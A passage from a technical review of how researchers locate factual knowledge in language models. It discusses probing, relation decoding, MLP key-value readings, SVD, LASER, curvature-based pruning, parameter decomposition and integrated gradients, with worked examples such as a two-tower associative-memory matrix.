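$$I(x^{\ell} \to Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid x^{\ell})$$

Here $H(Y \mid x^{\ell})$ is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the best probe in the family gives to the right answer, and $H(Y)$ is the same quantity for a probe that receives no information about the input. With three equally common sports, $H(Y) = \log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. A probe that always gives the right sport a probability of 0.60 has a conditional entropy of 0.74 bits, so it extracts 0.85 bits. One that always gives it 0.95 extracts 1.51 bits. Both probes are 100% accurate, so an improvement like this from one layer to the next would show up in usable information but not in accuracy. Estimates can fall below zero on test data if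 the probe does worse than one that ignores the hidden state.

None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe decodes, a limitation that Yonatan Belinkov raises in his 2022 review of probing classifiers. To test for use, take the state $x$ of one athlete and the state $x'$ of an athlete who plays another sport, and replace only the part of $x$ that the probe reads:

$$\tilde{x} = x + P(x' - x)$$

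where $P$ projects onto the space spanned by the probe's weight vectors. If the model now names the second athlete's sport, later layers read those directions. Google DeepMind used this kind of patching and found that it affects the model's output.

The test reintroduces output scoring, but only to check a direction that the probe has already found. The result also depends on which layer is edited, because editing the subject's state has no effect if no later layer uses it.

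### Athletes' sports in Pythia 2.8B

*Fact Finding* is the most thorough attempt so far to follow one kind of fact from probe to mechanism. Using 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players, Google DeepMind first looked for attention heads that directly affect the answer. They replaced each head's output with its output for an athlete from another sport and let the change reach only the final token scores. A few heads had a large effect, and the most important was head 20 in layer 16, which often reads from the last token of the athlete's name.

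This head also yielded a probe that needed no training. When a head reads from one position, it multiplies the state there by fixed matrices, and the model then converts the result into token scores with another matrix. Multiplying these matrices together, keeping only the scores for "baseball", "basketball" and "football", produces a linear classifier made entirely from the model's weights. When this classifier replaced all the later processing of the athlete's state, it named the right sport for 98% of the athletes, compared with 100% for the full model. This kind of probe is harder to overfit than a trained one, and the model demonstrably reads the directions it uses.

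The same classifier, applied to earlier layers, reached about 90% accuracy by layer 6 and levelled off around layer 8. Logistic regressions trained for each layer also did well on unseen athletes by layer 6. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind trained probes on two-token names, using ten random splits per layer. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the early layers but jumped markedly between layers 4 and 5.

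The next experiments tied the rise to particular components. Google DeepMind researchers replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages across prompts, which lowered accuracy only slightly. Doing the same in layer 0 or 1 lowered it drastically. They concluded that attention in the first two layers gathers the name and that the MLPs from layer 2 onwards look up the sport. A version with no preceding context and no later attention still reached 85% accuracy after layer 6, and up to 94% with more MLP layers. This test shows much more than a probe does, because the remaining weights have to produce the sport from the name with very little contribution from the rest of the model.

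In the same study, a probe and an output-scored method directly disagreed. When Google DeepMind used output-scored tracing to find which components fed the important head in layer 16, the MLPs of layers 8, 11 and 13 stood out, but by those layers a probe could already read most athletes' sports. Google DeepMind hypothesizes that these later MLPs amplify a signal that earlier ones produced. This is plausible because amplification raises the answer's score without adding many correct answers.

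Google DeepMind mainly aimed to explain how the MLPs perform the lookup, and they consider that they mostly failed. They first tested the simplest idea, that individual neurons recognize combinations such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and write out everything the model has memorized about that person. Two results contradicted it. The idea implies that the MLPs work independently of one another, but cutting the connections between them caused significant losses, especially for connections from layer 2. It also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about Michael Jordan, but across nine facts, the neurons that mattered for one were mostly unrelated to those that mattered for another.

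The second idea was that the first few MLPs scramble each name into a nearly unique code, which later MLPs look up. In its pure form, this idea predicts that probes do no better than chance until the lookup begins. Accuracy rises smoothly, which rules out the pure form, though the jump at layer 5 suggests some specialization. The Google DeepMind team thinks a weaker version may be partly true but found it extremely hard to test.

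They did find one neuron in layer 5 that responds more to baseball players. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random player of another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies an existing baseball signal, but it still separated baseball players from other athletes reasonably well after they removed the directions most closely tied to that signal. It contributes to the jump at layer 5 but doesn't fully explain it.

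The study supports early MLPs at the last subject token as the location of factual knowledge, but only in one model and for one relation. It does not show whether a single athlete's sport can be located more precisely than to a range of about five layers.

### Which relations a linear map can decode

One relation is a narrow basis for a general claim. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, mainly in GPT-J. They didn't train a classifier. They approximated the model's own computation from the subject's state $s$ to the final state $F(s)$, from which it predicts the answer:

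$$F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

The matrix $W$ is the Jacobian of $F$, so each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the output changes with one coordinate of the input. Both $W$ and $b$ were averaged over eight example subjects, and the factor $\beta$ was used because $W$ alone underestimated the size of the changes. The map is faithful for a new subject if it gives the same first token as the full model.

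Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations, but it varied widely. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method Hernandez and colleagues tried matched the model's answers more than 6% of the time on that relation. They suggest that the set of possible names for people and companies is too large for the model to encode linearly in a single layer. A flat probe curve for such a relation is therefore weak evidence that the subject's state lacks the fact. Applying the map to the subject's embedding also gave low faithfulness, so the early layers contribute most of what the map decodes.

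Hernandez and colleagues then inverted the map to calculate how to change a subject's state so that the model would give another answer. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the map predicted the model's answer. When they chose the layer and other settings to make the edits work best, the two success rates correlated at 0.84 across relations. The correlation was noticeably weaker when they chose the settings for faithfulness.

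For the sport relation, Hernandez and colleagues' map works from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then fails abruptly. They propose that later layers erase the information about the athlete to make room for predicting the next token. But the map depends on the Jacobian, which is zero once no later component reads the subject's state. If the heads that extract the sport have finished by layer 17, the map will fail even if that state still encodes the sport. When they removed the words "plays the sport of" from the prompt, so that the answer came straight after the name, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers. Both explanations fit that result, because the name is then also the final token and its state feeds directly into the prediction. An ordinary probe on layers 18 to 28, with the original prompt, would distinguish the two explanations.

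They also showed that a fact can often be decoded from a hidden state even when the model doesn't output it. Their prompts repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, to get GPT-J to repeat it. The model gave the right answer in 2% of 11,891 cases, but the linear map recovered it from the subject's last mention in 54%. With an explicit instruction to repeat the falsehood, the figures were 3% and 63%. A fact would be hard to find with an output-scored method under these conditions, since the correct answer's probability is close to zero.

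In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) examine why some relations decode much better than others. In OLMo-3-7B, they measured a faithfulness of 87.5% for the capitals of countries and 7.5% for people's fathers. They built a readout from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", using no information about the relation, and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer to each question. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

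They think a linear map works when the answer is prominent in the model's representation of the subject. The evidence is correlational, and in GPT-J and Qwen3 8B a simpler readout of the subject's state predicted faithfulness better. If they are right, though, linear probes are better at finding the facts a subject is famous for, and a map based on them may not apply to obscure ones.

Rohweder and colleagues also computed the attributes rate, which Geva and colleagues introduced to measure the share of top-ranked words that relate to the subject. Its correlation with faithfulness ranged from -0.55 to 0.00 across the seven models. A subject's state can evidently contain many related words without making a particular answer easy to decode. The attributes rate is useful for tracking enrichment in general, but a probe trained on the relation is better for looking for a specific fact.

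Their analysis of individual facts found two problems that affect any probing dataset. First, some names don't identify the intended subject. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the readout produced the beginning of "whistleblowing", apparently because the model associates the surname with a law firm known for that work. Second, many answers share a first token. In the relation between people and their universities, 29 of the 69 answers begin with "University", and the model gives that token for 54 of the 91 people, so a probe can score well without decoding which university someone attended.

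### Other tokens and other kinds of knowledge

Some layer-wise studies seem to contradict the early rise in *Fact Finding*. Most of the apparent conflict goes away once we compare what they measured:

| Study | Token probed | What the probe predicts | Where the information comes from | Where it is easy to decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Last token of the name | An athlete's sport | Weights | From about layer 6 |
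| Hernandez and colleagues | Last subject token | The model's answer | Weights | Layers 7 to 17, for sports in GPT-J |
| Lei and Cooper | Last token of the prompt | Properties of chemical elements | Weights | Middle layers onwards |
| Ju and colleagues | Tokens of a question | Which passage came before the question | Prompt | Upper layers |

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, studied 50 chemical elements in Llama models. They wrote 11 prompts for each element and property, such as "The atomic number of Mg is", and trained linear regressions on the hidden state at the last token. The middle layers already predicted properties such as atomic number and group (an element's column in the periodic table) well. But attention must first bring information about magnesium to the last token, so we would expect the score to rise in later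 layers there than at the subject's own token. The group became harder to decode in late layers if the prompt was a question, which the model would begin answering with a word like "The".

Lei and Cooper also predicted an element's group from prompts that asked for its atomic number. Up to the middle layers, this worked as well as using prompts that asked for the group. They conclude that models recall related attributes that the prompt doesn't mention. If prompts about the same element appear in both the training and test data, a simpler explanation could be that the last token's hidden state identifies the element and the probe has memorized its group. Assigning each element random properties would be a good control, as would a split that keeps all the prompts about an element together.

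Their intervention is less vulnerable to this problem. They arranged the elements on a spiral by atomic number and group, then predicted a missing element's hidden state from the states of the others. When they inserted the predicted state into layer 20 of Llama 3.1 70B, the model gave an atomic number within two of the correct one for 72% of elements, compared with 10% when the atomic numbers were shuffled. However, a similar procedure using prompts about numbers unrelated to chemistry reached 48%, so part of the success may reflect how the model represents numbers in general. The experiment supports the claim that layer 20 carries usable information about elements at that position, but it doesn't show which weights supplied that information.

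Ju and colleagues studied knowledge given in the prompt rather than memorized facts. They gave LLaMA 2 models a passage that supported either a true or a false claim, followed by a question, and trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of passage from the hidden states of the question's tokens. For each of 50 facts, only the passage changed, so the probe couldn't separate the examples using what the weights contain about the subject. They found that upper layers encode more of this prompt knowledge, which is compatible with memorized facts being stored in early layers.

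Even when a fact is in the prompt, a probe on one token can miss information available to the model. Ju and colleagues also put one of four invented passwords in the passage, so there were at most 2 bits of usable information. At the last token of the question in LLaMA 2 70B, the average was 1.08 bits in layers 35 to 39 and 1.87 bits in layers 50 to 54. After they added three irrelevant passages, the average fell to -0.53 bits in the earlier layers and 1.51 bits in the later ones. The models still answered with nearly 100% accuracy, presumably because the password remained available at earlier tokens, from which later layers could retrieve it.

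Truth probes add further confusion because researchers train them on statements of fact. A typical dataset would contain "The Space Needle is in Seattle", labeled true, and "The Space Needle is in Paris", labeled false, and the probe would read the state at the end of each statement. The probe only has to detect whether the statement is true, so it never has to decode "Seattle", and a single direction may work for cities, sports and chemical elements. If the model judges the statement by recalling the right city and comparing it with the one in the text, the recall must come first, perhaps many layers earlier and at another token. The layer where a truth probe starts to work would then be, at best, the latest layer at which the recall could have happened.

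## Locating facts by inspecting the weights

Causal tracing and probing both examine hidden states, so identifying the weights that supply "Seattle" takes a further inference. Inspecting the weights directly would avoid that inference. A method that never runs the model would also pass all three tests of independence from causal tracing, because it uses no prompts, corruption or answer probability. But none of the main methods has located an individual fact in a pretrained language model from the weights alone. The ones that come closest run the model at some stage, often to obtain its representation of a subject's name at a given layer.

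### Keys and values

An MLP layer's output is the sum $\sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$ over its neurons, each with a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had suggested by 2019 that this sum resembles a key-value memory. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison by proposing that each key detects a pattern in the text so far and that its value promotes the tokens likely to come next. They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 neurons per layer.

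To interpret the keys, they ran the model over its whole training set and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each sampled key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as fragments all ending in "substitutes". Patterns based on meaning, such as fragments all about television shows, were more common from layer 10 upwards.

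Researchers can interpret value vectors without running the model on any data. The model turns its final state into token scores by multiplying it by an output embedding matrix $E$, and a researcher can multiply a value vector $v_i$ by the same matrix. This gives every token $w$ a score $e_w \cdot v_i$, where $e_w$ is the token's output embedding. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the same projection applied to hidden states, where it is called the logit lens. The attributes rate also depends on this projection.

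Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, separated what the weights determine from what the input determines. When neuron $i$ adds its output to the state, it multiplies the unnormalized probability of token $w$ by

$$\exp(m_i \, e_w \cdot v_i), \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

The score $e_w \cdot v_i$ is fixed once training ends, while the coefficient $m_i$ changes with every input. If a value vector gives "Seattle" a score of 3, a coefficient of 0.01 multiplies the unnormalized probability of "Seattle" by $e^{0.03}$, or about 1.03, while a coefficient of 2 multiplies it by $e^{6}$, or about 400. So we can learn from the weights alone that a neuron is able to promote "Seattle", but not that it does so when the prompt is about the Space Needle.

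### Which layers are readable

Values in late layers predict the next word much better than values in early layers. For each neuron, Geva, Schuster and colleagues took the training fragment that most activated its key and checked whether the value's top-scoring token was the word that followed. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose quickly from layer 11, reaching 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected for a random token. Of the 100 values with the most confident projections, 97 were in layers 11 to 16.

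A looser test gave a different result. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues showed annotators the 30 top-scoring tokens for sampled value vectors and asked them to find any theme shared by at least four tokens. Themes appeared in every layer, and in a 12-layer GPT-2 they covered 20% to 65% of the top tokens, depending on the layer. One vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". People also see patterns in noise, but across all layers annotators linked 37% of the tokens to a theme for real vectors and only 16% for random ones. The relative gap was wider for themes based on meaning, at 24.9% against 4%.

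Early value vectors therefore contain some readable content, but it looks more like a topic than an answer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues suggest that lower layers may not use the same embedding space as the output. This makes sense because later layers can transform an early layer's output before it affects any token score. A neuron in layer 5 could encode "located in Seattle" in a form that a later attention head converts into the word "Seattle", and the projection would not reveal it.

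Causal tracing places recall in the early-to-middle MLPs, but vocabulary projection is least reliable in much of that region, which makes it hard to use as a check. If a search finds "Seattle" values only in late layers, that is only weak evidence against the tracing result, because late layers are where such values would be visible anyway.

One possible remedy is to project early values through the component that reads them. *Fact Finding* built its classifier by multiplying the matrices of one attention head with the output matrix. Applying the same product to the value vectors of earlier neurons would rank those neurons by how strongly they write "basketball" in the form this head uses. The ranking would use only the weights, although Google DeepMind found the head by running the model.

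### From a readable value to a fact

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection from MLP values to keys and attention weights, mainly in GPT-2. An attention head multiplies its input by a fixed matrix $W_{VO}$. They computed $E^\top W_{VO} E$, which scores every pairing of a token the head reads with a token it then promotes. In hand-picked heads, the top pairs related to topics such as geography, gender or spelling. The earlier finding that some GPT-2 heads map a subject to the right answer through their own weights came from applying this kind of analysis to heads that were active when the model recalled the fact.

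They also searched the MLPs by topic. They averaged the embeddings of words such as "cm", "kg" and "inches", ranked all value vectors by their dot product with that average, and found vectors about measurement. The same search worked for programming and animals. It is quick and doesn't require running the model, but it locates subject areas, and they did not test it on individual facts.

There is fairly good evidence that the projection captures something real about the layers. Dar and colleagues compared two BERT models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. After projection, each layer's parameters in one model tended to match those of the same layer in the other, while the matching looked random without projection.

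Suppose a researcher wants to find where GPT-2 XL stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They can rank all 307,200 of the model's value vectors (48 layers of 6,400 neurons) by their score for "Seattle", but the top vectors would probably also be used for facts about Boeing, the Seahawks and grunge. To narrow the list, the researcher has to use each neuron's key, which responds to the hidden state at "le", the last token of the name. That state reflects the whole name only after attention has brought in information from "Space" and "Need". No row of the embedding matrix represents the Space Needle, so the simplest way to get the state is to run the model on the name. For a single-token subject such as "France", the token's embedding could be a rough substitute, at least in the first layers.

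A single neuron may also be the wrong unit to inspect. In the 16-layer model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of examples, the top token for the whole MLP output differed from the top token of each of its neurons.

Zhang and colleagues note that many newer models use gated MLPs such as SwiGLU, which have an additional input matrix. A neuron's coefficient in these models is the product of two values computed from the state, and it can be strongly negative. A neuron with a negative coefficient promotes the tokens at the bottom of its value's ranking, so a search has to examine both ends of the ranking.

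### Singular value decomposition

If individual neurons are awkward units, one alternative is to look for better directions in the weight matrices. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i r_i^\top$$

Each piece reads the input along a direction $r_i$ and writes to the output along a direction $u_i$, with a strength $\sigma_i$ called the singular value. The reading directions are at right angles to one another, as are the writing directions. By convention, the strongest piece comes first.

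Beren Millidge and Sid Black applied SVD to GPT-2's weight matrices in 2022 and projected the resulting directions onto the vocabulary. Many directions produced lists of words with a clear common theme. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits them with observing that such directions are often interpretable, and the later *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* uses this observation to build a training-free method for MLPs. The approach takes little compute and covers a whole matrix at once, but SVD finds only orthogonal directions, and a model may not store facts that way.

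A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a matrix stores two facts, with keys $k_1$ for the Space Needle and $k_2$ for the Eiffel Tower and values $v_1$ for Seattle and $v_2$ for Paris:

$$W = v_1 k_1^\top + v_2 k_2^\top, \qquad k_1 = (1, 0), \quad k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$$

Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, which is plausible for two famous towers. The values are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles. Reading the matrix with the first key gives

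$$W k_1 = (k_1 \cdot k_1)\, v_1 + (k_2 \cdot k_1)\, v_2 = v_1 + 0.6\, v_2$$

The right answer wins, with some interference from Paris. By symmetry, $W k_2 = 0.6\, v_1 + v_2$, so the matrix stores both facts correctly. Its SVD, however, has these two pieces:

| Singular value | Reads along | Writes along |
|---|---|---|
| 1.265 | $(k_1 + k_2)$, scaled to length 1: (0.894, 0.447) | $(v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$ |
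| 0.632 | $(k_1 - k_2)$, scaled to length 1: (0.447, −0.894) | $(v_1 - v_2)/\sqrt{2}$ |

Each direction mixes the two facts in equal proportions. Projecting the first direction onto the vocabulary would give both "Seattle" and "Paris", and an annotator would label the direction "cities". That label is accurate, but the coherent theme results from mixing two facts. Interpretable singular directions are therefore weak evidence that SVD has found the units in which a model stores facts.

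The small piece also matters more than its size suggests. If we delete it, the matrix gives $0.8\,(v_1 + v_2)$ for both towers, a tie between Seattle and Paris, because only the small piece distinguishes the two facts. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) supports being cautious about discarding small pieces in real models. It compares the singular values of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B matrices with those expected of random matrices, and finds clear departures among the smallest values as well as the largest. Where the departures occur, the singular directions also overlap with directions in which the model's activations vary.

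Singular value decomposition can fail to separate facts even when the model stores each one in its own neuron. Suppose an MLP has two neurons whose value vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, are orthogonal and have length 1. Both singular values of the output matrix are then 1, so any rotation of $v_1$ and $v_2$ within their plane gives an equally valid decomposition. The algorithm might return $v_1$ and $v_2$ or an arbitrary mixture of them. When singular values are nearly equal, a slight change in the weights can rotate the singular directions a long way.

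SVD also ignores the nonlinearity between an MLP's two matrices. A neuron that subtracts 0.6 from its input and sets negative results to zero would output 0.4 for its own key and 0 for the other tower's key. The full MLP could then separate facts that overlap in each matrix. *Weight-based Decomposition* avoids this problem by studying bilinear MLPs, whose only nonlinearity is multiplying two linear functions of the input, but few pretrained models use them.

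Someone who has the keys can still separate the two facts. The vector $(1, -0.75)$ has a dot product of 1 with $k_1$ and 0 with $k_2$, so multiplying $W$ by it returns exactly $v_1$. The matrix contains all the information needed about the answers, but SVD lacks the list of inputs that the model uses to look them up.

### Scoring weights by what they do

Three more recent approaches judge a piece of a weight matrix partly by its effect. All use the model's behaviour on data, but none starts from a causal trace.

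Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced LASER (Layer-Selective Rank Reduction), which removes the small singular pieces of one matrix at a time. It works as follows:

1. Choose a type of matrix, such as the MLP input matrix, a layer, and the fraction of the singular pieces to keep.
2. Compute the SVD, keep the strongest pieces, and put the reduced matrix back into the model.
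3. Measure loss or accuracy on a set of questions, then repeat for other matrices, layers and fractions.

On CounterFact, reducing GPT-J's MLP matrices harmed performance in layers before about layer 20 and improved it in later ones. Even large reductions to the attention matrices had little effect. The best single-layer reduction raised the share of questions GPT-J answered correctly from 13.3% to 24.1% without further training. On a sample of its training text, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose only from 4.8 to about 5.0.

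The gains came mainly on facts that are rare in the training data. Before the reduction, GPT-J mostly answered questions about these facts with common words such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only the small pieces, it produced common words or wrong answers of the right type. They conclude that the small pieces in late layers add noise that hides weakly learned facts.

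If so, the hidden facts must be stored in the weights that remain, which fits an earlier storage site. But some of the gain may come from better guesses, since a model that names a language instead of answering "of" will sometimes name the right one. Distinguishing hidden facts from lucky guesses would take a screen like the one that Saynova and colleagues built. The harm in early layers is also ambiguous, because damage to an early MLP affects everything downstream, and the two-tower example shows that small pieces can distinguish one subject from another. Sharma and colleagues make no claim about where facts are stored. LASER is also limited as a check on tracing because it scores matrices by the model's answers, on the same dataset.

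*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo et al., 2025) ranks pieces of a model's weights by curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly in a given direction. Each memorized text has sharp curvature, but in different directions from other memorized texts. Averaged over a large body of text, those directions look flat, while directions that many inputs share stay sharp. Low average curvature therefore suggests that a piece has a narrow use.

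Computing curvature exactly is impractical for a large matrix, so the method uses a standard approximation called K-FAC. K-FAC needs the covariance $A$ of the layer's inputs and the covariance $G$ of the loss gradients at its outputs, both computed by running the model on ordinary text. If $a_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, and $g_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\mu_i$, the component of $W$ that maps $a_j$ to $g_i$ has a curvature of roughly $\lambda_j \mu_i$. The method keeps the components with high curvature and removes the rest.

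The two towers show why facts would be lost. Suppose that 99% of the inputs are $k_1$ and 1% are $k_2$. The inputs then vary most along a direction that is almost exactly $(1, 0)$, and very little along the other direction, which is close to $(0, 1)$. Removing the second direction barely changes the answer for the Space Needle. For the Eiffel Tower, the matrix now returns about $0.6\, v_1 + 0.36\, v_2$, so the answer changes from Paris to Seattle. SVD would have returned the same two directions however often each tower came up.

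Removing low-curvature pieces of the weight matrices strongly suppressed the recitation of memorized data in OLMo-2 language models and in vision transformers. In the language models, it also consistently harmed arithmetic and factual recall, but not logical reasoning or answering from a passage in the prompt. This is good evidence that factual recall depends on narrow, rarely used directions in the weights. However, the evidence concerns facts as a class and doesn't identify which piece corresponds to a particular fact. It also can't settle which layers store facts, because the curvature ranking mostly compares pieces within the same matrix.

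Parameter decomposition goes further and tries to divide the weights into separate mechanisms. Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of many pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. The directions need not be at right angles, and there can be more pieces than an SVD would allow. Training adjusts the pieces to meet these requirements:

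- Together, they add up to the original matrix.
- A small auxiliary network predicts how important each piece is for a given input. Randomly weakening the unimportant ones must leave the model's output almost unchanged.
- As few pieces as possible count as important for any one input.

In the two-tower example, this decomposition would meet all of them:

$$W = (v_1 + 0.6\, v_2)\,(1, -0.75)^\top + (0.6\, v_1 + v_2)\,(0, 1.25)^\top$$

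The first piece responds only to the Space Needle and the second only to the Eiffel Tower. Each gives the matrix's full output for its tower, including the interference. SVD could not produce these pieces because it uses no information about which inputs occur.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. Later in 2025, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs extended it to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They report finding pieces in GPT-2 small that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball. This is encouraging because it applies the method to a pretrained model and to the kind of fact that *Fact Finding* studied. However, the model could use the same basketball piece for many players, so finding that piece doesn't show where the model stores one player's sport. The method also relies heavily on running the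 model, since the choice of inputs affects the pieces it finds.

| Method | What it needs besides the weights | Finest result in a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting values onto the vocabulary | Nothing for values; text or the subject's state to identify what activates them | Topics and likely next words |
| SVD | Nothing | Themes |
| LASER (Sharma and colleagues) | Questions with known answers | Layers where removing small pieces harms or helps recall |
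| Loss curvature (Merullo and colleagues) | Activations and gradients on ordinary text | Pieces that recall of facts in general relies on |
| Parameter decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues; Christensen and Riggs) | Repeated runs on chosen inputs during training | Concepts such as a sport |

### Whether the architecture determines the site

The theory of associative memory, which studies how much a weight matrix can store and retrieve by key, suggests that a transformer could store facts in several places. If it could store them in only one, there would be less need for any of these methods.

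The basic model extends the matrix from the two-tower example to many facts. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a version where one matrix stores how likely each next token is for every input token. Because the embeddings are nearly at right angles to each other, multiplying the matrix by one token's embedding returns that token's entry and almost nothing else.

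In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) build by hand an MLP that stores facts. For each pair of a subject and a possible answer, one neuron has a key equal to the embedding of the subject plus the embeddings of every relation that links the two. Its value is the embedding of the answer. The layer squares each neuron's input. If the prompt contains the Space Needle and "is in the city of", the neuron for the Space Needle and Seattle matches both and adds $2^2 = 4$ to the score of "Seattle". A wrong city gets at most 2, with 1 from a neuron that matches only the subject and 1 from a neuron that matches only the relation. Two further neurons per pair let the layer recover a missing relation or subject.

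Anyone could read the facts off this MLP, since the projected key would list the subject and relation, and the projected value would list the answer. But with 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and 1,000 possible answers, the construction uses 3 million neurons to store 10,000 facts, about ten times as many neurons as GPT-2 XL has. Huang and colleagues point out that slightly overlapping embeddings allow a much more compact design, whose parameter count grows almost in proportion to the number of subjects times the number of relations. A model that has to store a lot in limited space would therefore tend to let facts overlap, which makes them hard to read.

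The compact design comes from *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024), which shows that shallow transformers can store facts at close to the best possible rate by combining associative memories. According to *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), this result holds whether the parameters that store the facts are in attention or in the MLP. The architecture therefore doesn't rule out Choe and colleagues' disputed claim that Qwen models store facts in early attention, though experiments may show that it is wrong.

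Ravfogel and colleagues add the embeddings as a possible site for storing facts. The associative-memory result assumes that each subject has a fixed random embedding. If training can change the embeddings, it can store facts in them directly by making each subject's vector a sum of the vectors for its attributes, such as birthplace and occupation. The MLP then only has to select the part of that sum that corresponds to the relation, without storing information about any individual subject.

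For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, they prove that an embedding of $6R \log N + 1$ dimensions is enough, with an MLP whose width also grows only with $R \log N$. If the model has one attention head per relation, the selection works without an MLP. The total number of parameters is about the same as in other designs, because the model still has to store the facts, but nearly all of that storage is now in the embedding table.

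They then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to find out whether ordinary training produces this solution. With trainable embeddings of at least 128 dimensions, the models memorized all the facts for up to 16 relations. With embeddings frozen at random values, they needed at least 512 dimensions to memorize 16 relations. A linear map could read each attribute almost perfectly from the trained subject embeddings but only at chance from the frozen ones, so in the frozen case the attention and MLP weights had to contain the facts.

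In their most informative experiment, they froze the trained model, drew new random answers for every subject, and replaced the old embeddings with ones calculated to encode those answers. The frozen MLP correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. It had not been trained on these facts, so it can't have been looking up stored pairs.

Causal tracing could mislead badly in a model like this. If someone corrupted the subject and then restored the MLP's output, the right answer would come back, and the MLP would get a high score even though it stores no facts. Zeroing the MLP would also destroy recall. But a probe on the embeddings would find every attribute before the first layer. This disagreement would suggest that the MLP selects facts rather than storing them.

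It is unclear how far this applies to large pretrained models. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five of them, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, to predict the output embedding of the answer's first token from the state at the last subject token. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. For facts about people, the average score was 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually 50 to 80% of the way through the network. So the embeddings account for a fair amount of the probes' success, though hints in people's names may explain part of that, and the layers add more.

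Subjects with several tokens are a problem for the strongest version of the idea, since a name like "Space Needle" has no embedding of its own that could store facts about it. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the same structure may instead form in intermediate layers, and that later layers then select from it. Some weights would then have to turn the name's tokens into the sum of attributes, and the early MLPs remain good candidates. Ravfogel and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational.

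A model's errors may also help distinguish the two kinds of storage. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the embeddings too small to hold all the facts, most errors were attributes of the right subject for the wrong relation, such as someone's occupation when the model was asked for their birthplace. At an accuracy of about 0.57, these made up 84% of errors with trainable embeddings and 39% with frozen ones. The researchers have not yet tested this on pretrained models, where answers of the wrong type should be rarer because a question's wording usually makes the expected type of answer clear.

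## Locating facts by gradients and neuron ablation

Gradients and ablation can test whether the model uses a neuron on a given prompt, which inspecting the weights can't show. Both involve running the model on a prompt about one fact and measuring how much the answer depends on each neuron, so they can identify individual neurons for individual facts. The drawback is that most of these methods score neurons by the probability of the answer, as causal tracing does.

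### Integrated gradients for one neuron

The gradient of the answer's probability with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the probability changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a quick estimate of the neuron's contribution, but the estimate fails where the probability has levelled off. Suppose that the probability of "Seattle" depends on a neuron's activation $w$ as

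$$P(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4w - 3)}}$$

and that the activation is 2, so the probability is 0.993. The gradient there is only 0.027, which gives an estimate of 0.053. But setting the neuron to zero would cut the probability to 0.047.

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017. Their method adds up the gradient along the whole path from zero to the actual value. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, apply it to MLP neurons. If neuron $i$ has activation $\bar{w}_i$ on the prompt, its score is

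$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar{w}_i}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P(\tfrac{k}{20} \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}$$

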